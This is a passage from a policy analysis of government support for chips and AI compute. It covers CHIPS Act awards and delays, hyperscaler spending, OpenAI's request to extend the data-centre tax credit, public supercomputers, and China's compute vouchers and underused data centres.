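Schmidt attributes more of the delay to contracts and procedure. Turning an agreed outline into a final contract meant negotiating what would happen if the company was sued, sold the project or broke export rules. These clauses protected the government but together slowed every deal. He would advise a future team to drop between a quarter and a half of them at the start and accept the extra risk. The office also chose to publish rules and invite applications instead of immediately bargaining with Intel and TSMC. Schmidt concedes that this slowed the process, but he thinks it won companies' trust, and Fisher says it made the packaging deals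 possible.

The effect of the delay is hard to measure. Some companies began building before they had a contract because they expected to claim the credit or win an award. Smaller suppliers had less money to start early. By mid-2025 Commerce had made no awards under its separate call for smaller projects in materials and equipment, opened in September 2023.

### What the officials would do differently

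Fisher most regrets that the office had no real means of creating demand. Intel and Samsung needed customers who would risk moving orders from TSMC, and the office could do little for those customers beyond covering some of the cost of adapting their chip designs to another manufacturer's process. Fisher doubts that Congress would have approved more, because the money would have gone to some of the world's most valuable companies. He praises the Trump administration's use of price floors and guaranteed purchases for rare earths.

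AI has since created the demand for chips that the office could not buy. This demand helps every chipmaker fill its factories, but it doesn't necessarily give buyers a reason to try a second supplier. Fisher argues that a market with only one capable manufacturer is unhealthy, which is why the office backed Intel and Samsung as well as TSMC.

Schmidt would make tax credits the default. Another reason to do so, according to Erten and colleagues, is that investors bear more of the loss when they overestimate a project's returns. They also point out that credits do little for new companies with no taxable income. Schmidt himself notes that a credit can't provide officials whose job is to make an industry succeed, since the Treasury officials who write tax rules try to prevent abuse.

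### The turn towards AI memory, optics and packaging

In July 2026 Commerce signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million, which would fund research and development rather than mass production. GlobalFoundries could receive up to $300 million to place optical connections beside AI processors, so that data travels between chips as light, which is faster and uses less energy. Kepler could receive up to $245 million for a new kind of AI memory, and Multibeam up to $140 million for equipment used in advanced packaging. The other four, including Extropic, a developer of low-power computing, could together receive up to $189 million.

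Cytera welcomes this as a change of strategy, from counting fabs to strengthening the stages most likely to hold up AI production. The targets fit the evidence that memory and packaging limited AI chip production in 2025 more than processor fabrication did. But the change is smaller than it looks, because the earlier awards to Amkor and SK hynix already supported packaging for AI, and $874 million is less than 3 per cent of the direct funding Commerce had awarded by July 2025.

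The companies have not received this money yet. NIST says that Commerce must carry out further checks before it makes final awards. Commerce also intends to take a minority stake in each company, according to the trade website AnySilicon.

Additionality is harder to judge for research than for a factory. NIST expects the GlobalFoundries award to bring the company's optical technology forward by two to three years, which implies that the company would have developed it eventually without the award. Two years could matter a lot in AI, but the forecast came with the award announcement, and nobody has tested it. Start-ups with unproven technology may depend more on public money, and are also more likely to fail.

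AI is also only one of the programme's current priorities. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 9 Companies* describes $2 billion for quantum computing, more than twice what the July letters offer for AI hardware. In October, Commerce signed four more letters worth up to $389 million for chips used in energy systems, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 4 Companies* (2026).

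Some companies now receive several kinds of support, which makes it harder to work out which of their projects needed the money. GlobalFoundries has $1.6 billion in manufacturing awards, and in September it won up to $375 million more for quantum chip research (NIST, *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with GlobalFoundries*, 2026). With the optics money, its awards could reach almost $2.3 billion, before any tax credits.

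## Is private money building too little AI compute?

The Section 48D credit subsidises chip factories but not the data centres that use the chips. Companies have financed the data centres mostly with private money. Between July and September 2026, four American hyperscalers spent about $70 billion a month on capital projects. One month of that spending is more than twice the direct CHIPS Act funding that the Commerce Department had awarded to chip plants by mid-2025.

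OpenAI has nevertheless asked the US government to extend the credit to data centres. As with chip plants, the case for doing so depends on how much extra compute the money would bring and who besides investors would gain from it.

### How much companies are spending

Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, puts the third-quarter capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta at just over $210 billion, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. All four expect to spend more in 2026 than they or outside analysts expected in January.

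| Company | Spent, July–September 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $210.2 billion | at least $630 billion | $720–740 billion |

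Their guidance for 2027 does not yet include figures. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more", and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Analysts expect the four to spend $1.04 trillion, according to a report by the investment bank Jefferies that 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026) summarises. The research firm TrendForce expects a larger group of nine, including Oracle and four Chinese companies, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and over $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

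The companies don't publish a single figure for AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) reports in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's plan is largely for AI data centres but also covers robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, accounted for about 65 per cent of the company's third-quarter spending. If that share held all year, some $77 billion of Amazon's $220 billion would go to other things, leaving roughly $650 billion across the four companies. Even that is too high for AI alone, because cloud companies also buy servers for ordinary computing. Still, AI clearly explains most of the growth. Alphabet says that the vast majority of its third-quarter spending went on technical infrastructure to support its AI investments.

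The general tax code has given this boom some help. A July 2025 law lets any American company deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year it starts using it. But the companies have raised their spending plans by at least $80 billion since January without a federal credit for data centres.

### Where the money comes from

Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus what it spends on buildings and equipment. The four companies' combined free cash flow fell from $209 billion in the year to September 2025 to $62 billion in the year to September 2026. In the latter year, Amazon generated $168.3 billion in cash and spent about $211 billion on property and equipment, leaving it $42.4 billion short (Amazon, 2026).

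Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121 per cent of the cash it took in, according to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026). The company sold $12.4 billion of stock and borrowed $28.7 billion by issuing notes. It could still report a profit because accounting rules spread the cost of equipment over its expected life. Alphabet expects servers to last six years, so a $60,000 server reduces its profit by only about $10,000 a year. If AI chips lose their value sooner, today's profits are overstated.

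These totals leave out some of the spending. Meta has arranged two data centre projects, in Louisiana and Texas, that are together expected to cost $41 billion. It will pay 20 per cent of that and then rent the buildings, starting in 2028 for one project and 2029 for the other. Other investors must cover the remaining $33 billion or so, and Meta's rent will repay them.

Long contracts also support the construction. Signed orders let a cloud company invest with more confidence and show lenders where their repayments will come from. AWS had $578 billion of unfilled orders, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. Hyperscalers make long commitments as buyers too. Alphabet has committed to $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of leases and other obligations, some of which run past 2031, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*.

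AI developers make some of the largest commitments. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, in a filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). Adding companies' commitments together could count the same spending twice, because one company's commitment can be another company's order.

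Suppliers also invest in their customers. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, which rents computers from it. In September 2025 Nvidia announced a non-binding letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed Nvidia systems. Some of the money in such deals comes back to the supplier as sales. These deals can get a good project built sooner, but they make demand look stronger than it would if the customer had to raise the money from outsiders. They also concentrate risk, because a supplier whose customer fails loses both the sales and the investment.

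### What OpenAI asked for

Microsoft can mostly pay for data centres out of profits, but OpenAI cannot. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that its Stargate programme had nearly 7 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned, at a cost of over $400 billion in three years (OpenAI, 2025). In the same letter it asked the government to extend the 35 per cent CHIPS Act tax credit to AI data centres, AI server makers, and makers of electrical grid parts such as transformers and the special steel inside them. OpenAI argued that a broader credit would "lower the effective cost of capital" and draw in private investment (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI calls for CHIPS Act tax credit to be extended*, 2025). Only Congress can change the credit, and OpenAI suggested that the administration work with Congress on it (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Asks US to Expand Chips Tax Credit to AI Data Centers*, 2025).

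This argument shows that a credit would lead to more building, but not that the country needs more. Any subsidy lowers the cost of capital. If a data centre will earn enough to repay investors, they have a reason to pay for it, as Baldwin said of infant industries. If it won't, OpenAI has to name a wider benefit that justifies the loss. The best candidates are national security and keeping AI development in the United States. But American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, so another data centre would probably add less to national security than a new source of advanced chips.

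Shortly after OpenAI sent the letter, its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, went further and suggested that the government could "backstop the guarantee that allows the financing to happen". She soon withdrew the remark, saying that the word "backstop" had "muddied the point", and White House officials indicated that they were not considering such guarantees. But OpenAI did not withdraw the letter's requests, which included grants, loans and loan guarantees for suppliers of materials such as copper, aluminium and electrical steel.

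Loan guarantees appeal to politicians because they cost nothing on the day they are signed. Suppose the government guarantees a $50 billion loan for a data centre. If the borrower has a one in ten chance of failing, and selling the site would recover half the loan, the expected cost to the taxpayer is $2.5 billion. If the borrower succeeds, its shareholders keep all the profit. Guaranteeing ten such loans would not spread the risk much, because a fall in demand for AI would hurt all ten borrowers at once.

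Senator Elizabeth Warren, the most senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, made a similar objection in a November 2025 letter to the White House. She thinks tax credits and guarantees are useful tools for critical industries, but objects to putting taxpayers at risk while executives and investors take the gains. She pointed out that OpenAI had lost $13.5 billion in the first half of 2025, more than three dollars for every dollar of revenue. Her larger worry was that OpenAI might be tying itself so closely to the government and the economy that the state would have to rescue it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has denied that the company wants a bailout. Warren's evidence for a deliberate strategy is circumstantial, but the danger exists whether or not anyone intends it.

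### Subsidies that data centres already receive

Some critics think the existing credit already goes too far. In *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, written for the free-market Cato Institute, Michel (2026) calls it a data centre subsidy that no one is talking about. He argues that the easiest way for Congress to stop subsidising the AI build-out is to let the credit expire on schedule at the end of 2026.

A data centre gains from the credit only if the credit makes chips cheaper, which is unlikely to happen quickly. While chips are scarce, a manufacturer can charge what buyers will pay and keep the credit as profit. Data centres would gain more over several years if the credit leads to more American fabs and the extra output lowers prices. Most leading-edge chips still come from Taiwan, where fabs can't claim the credit. So Michel is right about the direction of the effect, but the benefit to data centres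 has probably been small so far.

State and local tax breaks, commonly an exemption from sales tax on servers, help data centres more directly. If a $10 billion site spends 65 per cent of its budget on servers and networking equipment, as Alphabet did in the third quarter, waiving a 6 per cent sales tax saves the company $390 million. The company saves a similar amount when it replaces the equipment, perhaps six years later, so the exemption costs the state much more over time than a single payment for a factory building of the same value.

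Like local bids for factories, the exemption may only move a data centre from one state to another, so the country gets much less for the money than the winning state does. A federal credit would then subsidise the same servers a second time.

Bloomberg Government's opinion article *OpenAI’s Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* cites these state tax breaks, strained local grids and higher electricity bills in its case against OpenAI's request. It proposes that Congress attach clear, measurable public benefits to any support. That would give the public more for its money, but it would not reduce the number of data centres that companies would have built without a subsidy.

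### What a 35 per cent credit would buy

Spending of $725 billion by the four companies in 2026 would be near the bottom of their current guidance. If all of it qualified for a 35 per cent credit and the credit led to no extra building, the government would pay $254 billion for that year, about two and a half times Todd Fisher's estimate for the Section 48D credit and the chip grants combined.

If the credit did lead companies to spend more, it would cost the government more in total but less per extra dollar of company spending. The formula used for the chip subsidies also gives this cost per extra dollar.

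| Rise in spending because of the credit | Extra spending | Cost of the credit | Cost per extra dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $36 billion | $266 billion | $7.35 |
| 10% | $73 billion | $279 billion | $3.85 |
| 25% | $181 billion | $317 billion | $1.75 |
| 54% | $392 billion | $391 billion | $1.00 |

For these four companies and this year, the bills in the table are an upper bound, because some of the spending goes on warehouses, robots, satellites and data centres abroad, and Congress could exclude projects that companies had already started. If only half the spending qualified, the basic cost would fall from $254 billion to $127 billion. The extra investment would halve too, so the cost per extra dollar would stay the same unless the excluded projects were the ones least likely to respond to the credit. The basic cost would also rise with investment. At the $1.04 trillion that analysts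 expect for 2027, it would be $364 billion, not counting credits claimed by Oracle, OpenAI or any other company.

Nobody knows how much a credit would raise spending. The hyperscalers' recent behaviour suggests they would respond little, since they already intend to build about as fast as they can get equipment and power. Smaller companies that depend on borrowing might respond more. If the credit treated every company alike, most of the money would go to the hyperscalers.

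The table also assumes that prices stay the same, which is unrealistic when suppliers are short of parts. Manufacturers can't quickly expand the output of high-bandwidth memory or advanced packaging, so if a credit made every buyer willing to pay more, much of the extra spending would go to higher prices. Suppose spending rose by 10 per cent but half the increase came from higher prices. The government would then pay $279 billion for only about $36 billion of extra equipment at the old prices, or roughly $7.70 per dollar of extra equipment.

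Component prices are already rising, so the growth in spending overstates the growth in computing power. Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, said that about three-quarters of the company's third-quarter capital spending went on short-lived assets, mostly processors, and that this included higher memory and storage costs (陆, *微软最新财报出炉*, 2026). TrendForce also expects more expensive components to raise the average price of a server rack in 2027 (EconoTimes, *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion*, 2026). Much of any further increase in spending would also leave the United States, because South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory.

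Higher prices do eventually encourage suppliers to expand, so a ten-year credit would add more compute than a two-year one, but it would also cost much more. It would be cheaper to subsidise the scarce parts. For that reason, the request for grid equipment is the strongest part of OpenAI's proposal. OpenAI said that direct funding could cut the wait for transformers, switchgear and cables from years to months. That may be optimistic, since the factories that make them also take time to build. But transformer makers might hesitate to expand for a boom that could end, and a subsidy or purchase commitment could persuade them to do so. If AI demand fell, the factories would still be useful to homes and other industries.

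### Could companies be building too much?

Private incentives can produce too much investment as well as too little. Suppose a new data centre costs $2.5 billion and brings its owner $3 billion in profit before that cost, but $2 billion of the profit comes from customers who leave a rival. The owner gains $500 million, but the industry as a whole has spent $2.5 billion to earn an extra $1 billion. Customers may gain from the competition, but the owner's profit is a poor measure of the benefit. Companies also worry about falling behind rivals if they don't build. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told investors that the company had to invest to stay in the lead.

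Investors have begun to doubt that all of this spending will pay off. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Alphabet's shares fell almost 13 per cent in a day after its third-quarter results, although its cloud revenue had more than doubled. Analysts were worried about its search business as well as its AI spending. The Jefferies report found that lenders were charging companies noticeably more interest and that default insurance had become more expensive. Christopher Wood, a strategist at Jefferies, thinks AI capital spending may peak in 2026 or at least pause.

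The AI developers whose contracts support much of this construction are also growing more slowly. Anthropic's revenue grew about 47 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, to $17 billion, after growing about 144 per cent the quarter before. Its $895 billion of commitments equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter level. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune covered in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026). OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Neither company needs to pay its commitments at once, and a business growing 47 per cent a quarter could cover them, but not if it stopped growing. The cloud companies' order books would then shrink too.

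The hyperscalers reply that they still can't meet demand. Hood said in October that Microsoft had "demand that exceeds supply". Jassy said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast. AWS grew by 39 per cent, its fastest rate in nearly five years. Anthropic's costs also suggest a shortage. It blamed its third-quarter operating loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts, which a company would be unlikely to sign if it could get cheaper capacity in time.

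This is good evidence that the data centres open today are not a mistake, but weaker evidence about those that will open in 2028 or 2029. Some of the demand comes from AI developers spending investors' money, and it would fall if the investors stopped funding them. Computing needs could also change. Meta expects to make its Muse AI model more than ten times cheaper to run within a year, so requests would have to rise tenfold to keep the same chips busy. Cheaper answers may well attract enough new users to do that, but no contract guarantees it.

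If companies overbuild with their own money, their shareholders bear most of the loss, and the buildings and power lines remain. Taxpayers become involved when the losses threaten banks or pension funds, or when the government considers a company too important to fail. Lenders who expect a rescue charge less for risky loans, which leads to more building. The recent rise in borrowing costs suggests that lenders are not counting on a rescue.

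In Barwick and colleagues' shipyard simulations, subsidies worked better when they rose in slumps. A data centre credit in 2026 would arrive in a boom, when companies need it least and equipment is most expensive. The same payment would keep more builders at work in a slump, although it might then be hard to tell a useful subsidy from a bailout.

### Power, permits and local votes

Spending more has a limited effect on the speed of construction when companies are waiting for electricity, equipment or permission. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside companies had delivered data centre capacity late, not because it wanted less. OpenAI's Stargate figures imply a cost of roughly $50 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt. If the four hyperscalers spent $725 billion entirely on data centres at that price, in a year they would add data centres that need about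 13 to 15 gigawatts of power. All the AI chips sold by the start of 2026 would need about 20 gigawatts.

OpenAI wants the United States to add 100 gigawatts of generating capacity every year. According to Latitude Media's *OpenAI pushes the White House to invest in the grid*, it asked the government for subsidies, and also to remove or modernise energy regulations and pay for training workers. Faster approvals cost the Treasury very little. Where a project is waiting for a grid connection, they would add more compute than a 35 per cent credit, because a developer that already has the money and the chips gains nothing from a cheaper building it can't power.

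But permits exist partly to protect other people. A large new data centre can raise electricity bills for everyone on the same grid, and it may also use a lot of water or run generators that pollute the air. Developers ignore these harms unless someone makes them pay, so they may build too many data centres in some places, even if the country as a whole would benefit from more.

On 3 November 2026, voters in ten American states decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, most of which would restrict construction in some way. The count is CNBC's, as reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026). Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and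 air pollution. The results show that opponents can win where a project becomes a public issue, but not what the average American town would accept, because the places that held votes were probably those with the strongest opposition.

Companies could pay to remove the objections. A developer that pays for its own power plant and grid upgrades, and compensates its neighbours, gives a town a reason to approve the project. It also bears costs that would otherwise fall on other people, so it will build only where the data centre is worth more than the harm. A federal tax credit would do little to win local approval, because the money would go to the data centre's owner and the neighbours would still face higher bills.

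## What have governments got from funding AI compute themselves?

Some governments buy machines and give researchers time on them. Others subsidise chip rental for start-ups, and in China local authorities have backed whole data centres. Much of this spending is additional, because private investors had little reason to give a university thousands of chips or to put a data centre in a remote province. It is less clear whether the chips do enough useful work to justify their cost, or whether the benefit reaches the intended recipients.

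### Public computers in Britain, the EU, India and the United States

Britain's main public supercomputer for AI research, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025. Researchers and small companies can apply for free time on it. The EU's AI Factories offer start-ups and scientists time on public supercomputers, along with advice and training. The largest of those supercomputers, JUPITER in Germany, started up in September 2025.

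India's government buys few chips itself. It pays up to 40 per cent of the price when start-ups, researchers and public bodies rent chips from approved private companies. The subsidy is part of the IndiaAI Mission, which has a budget of about 10,000 crore rupees ($1.14 billion), according to *Sovereign AI* (Singh and Sengupta, 2025). That budget also has to pay for language tools and model development.

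In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot in January 2024 that gives academics computing time, much of it donated by companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. The national laboratories own far bigger machines, but one of them, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore, is mainly for simulating nuclear weapons.

| Machine or programme | Public money | Chips | Announced next |
|---|---|---|---|
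| Isambard-AI (UK) | £225 million | 5,448 | Twenty times the public AI capacity by 2030 |
| JUPITER (EU and Germany) | €500 million | about 24,000 | Up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each |
| IndiaAI Mission | $1.14 billion for the whole mission | about 38,000 on offer in late 2025 | More chips from private providers |
| El Capitan (US) | $600 million | about 44,500 | A 100,000-chip machine at Argonne National Laboratory |

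The promises in the last column are much larger than what was running when governments made them. A single gigafactory would hold four times as many chips as JUPITER.

Even the promised machines are small compared with private capacity. If each chip in the table counts as one H100, the four machines total about 112,000, or 0.7 per cent of the 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the end of 2025. Amazon alone installs about one AI chip every 14 seconds, so it would install 112,000 in less than three weeks, although some of its chips are weaker.

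A programme this small can matter a great deal to a university, which can't outbid a hyperscaler for chips, but it can't make a country a leading AI power. High use of free machines is weak evidence that a programme is worthwhile, since people will usually find something to do with free computing time. It would be better to ask whether the projects could have gone ahead on rented chips, and what the researchers found.

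### China's compute vouchers

A compute voucher pays part of a company's bill for renting computing time. Chinese cities introduced them in 2023, and the central government encouraged others to follow. FPRI's *From Vouchers to Visas* (2025) puts the typical voucher at $140,000 to $200,000, though Zhejiang province offered to cover up to 8 million yuan ($1.1 million).

Chinese local governments have modest budgets for subsidising AI compute. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) reports that Beijing sets aside 100 million yuan a year and pays up to 30 per cent of a company's compute costs, while Shenzhen sets aside 500 million and pays up to half. Chengdu has allocated 100 million yuan and Shandong province 30 million, with another billion planned, according to Notebookcheck's *China expands AI subsidies with computing power vouchers to boost SME adoption*.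 Hohhot, in Inner Mongolia, provides 50 million a year (Lian, 2026). Leaving out Shandong's planned billion, these five budgets add up to 780 million yuan (about $115 million), or about 1 per cent of the 79.2 billion yuan that the internet company Tencent spent on capital projects in 2025.

Shanghai's 2026 rules tie voucher money to actual use. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2026) pays only for chips rented from a provider with no ownership link to the applicant, which makes it harder for a group of companies to bill itself. Applicants must submit an audit of what they paid and a list of computing jobs whose start and end times match the machine's logs to the second. Officials can ask to see the log for any entry. The form also calculates how many of the rented chip-days the company used, and a company that breaks the rules has to return the money. These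 checks can catch a company that leaves rented chips idle, but they don't show whether it would have rented the same chips without the voucher.

Cities have also begun to subsidise the use of finished models. Shanghai now offers "model vouchers" to companies that buy access to someone else's model, and Beijing E-Town (2026), a development zone in the capital, pays up to 65 per cent of the price at the time of purchase. Such schemes may suit small firms better than compute vouchers, because most small firms will never train a model.

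### State-backed data centres and idle chips

China's larger programme, called Eastern Data, Western Computing, began in 2022. Most of the population and technology companies are in the east, while land, wind and sunshine are plentiful in the west. The plan was to send work that can wait, such as training, to western data centres and keep work that needs an instant answer near the users.

Local governments competed to take part, offering cheap rent, tax breaks and subsidies. Shaanxi, which the central government had not chosen as a hub, built 22 large data centres in the hope of becoming one, according to *Abundant electricity isn't enough* in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist. Across China, officials and companies announced more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024 and had finished at least 150 by the end of 2024.

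Many of the new centres were underused. The highest estimate is that up to 80 per cent of the new capacity was idle. This figure is rough, because it comes from Chinese local publications by way of MIT Technology Review and TechRadar's *China has spent billions of dollars building far too many data centers*. The Strategist reports more narrowly that some western centres ran at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, against a government goal of over 60 per cent. It attributes this to remote sites lacking fast fibre-optic lines, skilled staff and nearby customers, and to the delay that people in Shanghai notice when a chatbot runs on a machine thousands of kilometres away.

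Cheap power was a poor reason to accept those drawbacks. Solar power in the west sold for as little as 0.19 yuan per kilowatt-hour, compared with up to 0.43 yuan in parts of the east. An H100 and the equipment around it draw about 1.4 kilowatts, so moving them west would save at most about 2,900 yuan ($430) a year. If the chip and its share of the server cost $30,000 and last six years, they cost $5,000 a year whether or not anyone uses them. Leaving the chip idle for an extra 9 per cent of the time would cancel the saving.

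The pattern resembles China's shipyards, where subsidies for new entrants attracted the least efficient producers. Beijing's response was similar too. President Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province had to develop AI and computing power, and Beijing barred new large data centres in cities where existing ones run below half capacity. The current five-year plan (2026–2030) gives central planners more say over where capacity goes. It also continues work on a national network to send computing jobs to underused machines, as analyst Kendra Schaefer explains in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026).

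Building has not slowed, though. Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, puts China's AI computing capacity at 2,185 exaflops in June 2026, 177 per cent more than a year earlier. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations per second, roughly the output of a thousand H100s. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that in 2025 the research firm IDC expected about 2,800 exaflops by 2028. The official total equals about 2.2 million H100s. That is well above what Epoch AI's estimate of Chinese companies' share implies, probably because the official total counts older and weaker chips at their full rated speed. The total includes private data centres, so it doesn't show how much of the capacity the state paid for.

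Local governments in China are still starting computing projects. In July 2026, officials in Shatian, a small town in the southern city of Dongguan, announced plans for a 100 billion yuan ($14.7 billion) computing park on a barren island, to be finished by 2030. *Backlash vs boom* (Chen, 2026) reports that Jiashan county, near Shanghai, has opened the first half of a 5 billion yuan data centre, which is operating with 15 exaflops of computing power.

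China now has idle chips and a shortage of computing power at the same time. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports three mismatches that Zheng Zheng of Shanghai Science and Technology Network Communication described at an industry conference in November 2026. Training needs large clusters, but inference needs small blocks of chips. Machines are busy at peak hours and idle at night, with no cheaper night rate to spread the load. Places with cheap power lack customers. An executive at Tencent's cloud business told the same conference that demand was growing three times as fast as supply, though his business sells computing power.

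Zheng also wants operators to report how much time their chips spend on productive work, since a chip can be installed and rented out but still sit idle. If 80 per cent of a centre's chips are installed, customers have rented 70 per cent of those, and the rented chips are busy half the time, an average of only 28 per cent of its chips are working, though officials who count installed chips would report 80 per cent.

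China has another reason to keep building data centres in the west. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma 2026) points out that the biggest clusters are in the regions that waste the most wind and solar power, and that the new energy plan treats computing as a source of demand for it. A data centre that uses power that would otherwise be wasted has some value even when its customers pay little. But it uses that power only when its chips are running, so idle centres fail on this goal too.

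### What export controls changed

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to sell China the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Nvidia designed weaker versions to fit the rules, and the US government later restricted some of those too. Chinese governments and companies could still spend freely, but much of their money could no longer buy the best chips.

Tencent had plenty of cash, but its capital spending rose only 3 per cent in 2025 and missed its target. Its president, Martin Lau, blamed the supply of GPUs, saying that the company wanted to buy them but for a long time could not (China Securities Journal, 2026). Export controls are the most likely cause, though the worldwide scarcity of chips is another possible one. In the first quarter of 2026, Tencent's capital spending was 31.9 billion yuan, 40 per cent of the total for all of 2025.

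Ma cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that the biggest American hyperscalers spend about eight times as much on AI infrastructure as the four largest Chinese firms. He suggests that Chinese companies may spend less because they can rely on state-backed data centres. If so, some public money replaced private money, and public funding added less to total investment than it appears to have. But Tencent was trying to spend more and couldn't, which suggests that scarce chips held back private investment at least as much as public data centres did.

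A shortage also limits what a voucher can do. Suppose a city has 1,000 advanced chips, all rented out at $2 an hour. If every customer gets a 30 per cent voucher, the owners can raise the price to $2.86, the customers still pay $2, and the city has the same 1,000 chips. If only start-ups get vouchers, they can outbid larger companies for some of the chips, which is closer to what the cities wanted, but the number of chips stays the same. Charlie Chai, an analyst at 86Research, said when the vouchers were new that they help with cost but not with scarcity (OODA Loop, *China offers AI computing vouchers to its underpowered start-ups*).

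Vouchers could do more good where chips are idle, and China plans to use them that way, by matching small firms with spare capacity through national platforms (China Daily, *China explores token banks for SMEs*, 2026). But idle chips are often unsuitable. Liang (2026), in *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short*, attributes the low use of older and mid-range chips partly to software that doesn't run on them. A start-up with programs written for Nvidia chips has to rework them for Huawei's, and a 30 per cent discount may not cover the cost of the engineers' time.

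China has therefore started paying companies to use domestic chips. In November 2025 it introduced electricity subsidies of up to 50 per cent for data centres that run on them, since those chips need more power for the same work. The subsidies also create demand for Chinese chipmakers, much as American defence orders once did for the makers of integrated circuits. RAND's *China's Evolving Industrial Policy for AI* points out that companies can't use the same chips and money both to build better models this year and to become independent of American suppliers. RAND credits most of the growth in Chinese AI to private firms and counts the allocation of chips among the wasteful parts of the state's contribution.

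Schaefer thinks the focus on using existing machines better is sensible, because the state can do little more to speed up the engineering of advanced chips. She cites a figure from a state-backed think tank that China uses about 28 per cent of its cloud capacity, compared with about 60 per cent in the United States. Doubling China's rate would double the capacity in use without adding any chips, although much of the extra capacity would come from older ones.

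### Who gains from a compute subsidy

A subsidy can change prices all along the chain from chips to users, so the company that receives it may not keep the benefit. Two recent economic models of these effects give different results.

Qian and colleagues model one AI developer and two competing firms that adapt its model for uses such as legal work. Each firm pays the developer to fine-tune the model (train it further) on the firm's own data, then pays again whenever its customers use the result. More data, V, makes a better product. Fine-tuning costs the developer c_F·V² in compute for each firm, and the firm's cost of cleaning the data depends on a second parameter, c_V. If the government pays a share x of the compute cost, the developer charges less for fine-tuning, the firms use more data, their products improve, and consumers always gain.

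The government's bill is x·c_F·V² for each firm, and the subsidy is worth its cost only if consumers gain more than that. Qian and colleagues prove that this can happen only when

c_F + 2c_V < ĉ

where ĉ is a threshold that depends on how closely the firms compete. When compute or data preparation is expensive, firms add little data even with help, so the government mostly pays for work they would have done anyway. The rate matters as well. Above a certain x, firms fine-tune so much that the bill grows faster than the benefit.

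Governments tend to offer subsidies when compute is expensive, but in the economic model that is when consumers' gains are least likely to cover the full public cost. The case for a subsidy improves as chips get cheaper. This test is strict because it leaves out profits, and the developer's profits always rise with a subsidy. A government that also valued the growth of its AI companies would approve more subsidies. The firms that adapt the developer's AI model can lose, because better products attract more use and the developer raises its fee.

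Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025, revised November 2026), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, study a subsidy for each use of a model, as in E-Town's scheme. An established developer sells to a company that builds a product on its model, and a rival developer arrives later. The established developer chooses a high or low fee and how open to be, meaning how much it publishes that helps others adapt the model. Openness attracts customers now but makes it easier for them to move to the rival. Customers also learn how the model behaves as they use it, and that experience ties them to the established developer.

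When this learning is strong, the developer charges the low fee to get the customer working with its model early, and earns the money back later. A subsidy increases use, and each extra use earns more at the high fee, so the developer may switch to the high fee. In one of the paper's numerical examples, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. A customer that paid 0.8 before the subsidy now pays 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.0. The developer also becomes less open, which makes the model harder to adapt. The customer does less with it, and everyone except the developer is worse off, even before counting the public money.

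That happens only within a certain range of learning strength. In a range where learning is weaker, the subsidy leads the developer to become fully open, and both developers, the customer and consumers gain. In other ranges, the fee doesn't change and the customer keeps the subsidy. The jump from 0.8 to 2.5 is also partly due to the set-up, which gives the developer only two fees to choose from. If it could set any fee, it might absorb some of the subsidy instead of more than all of it.

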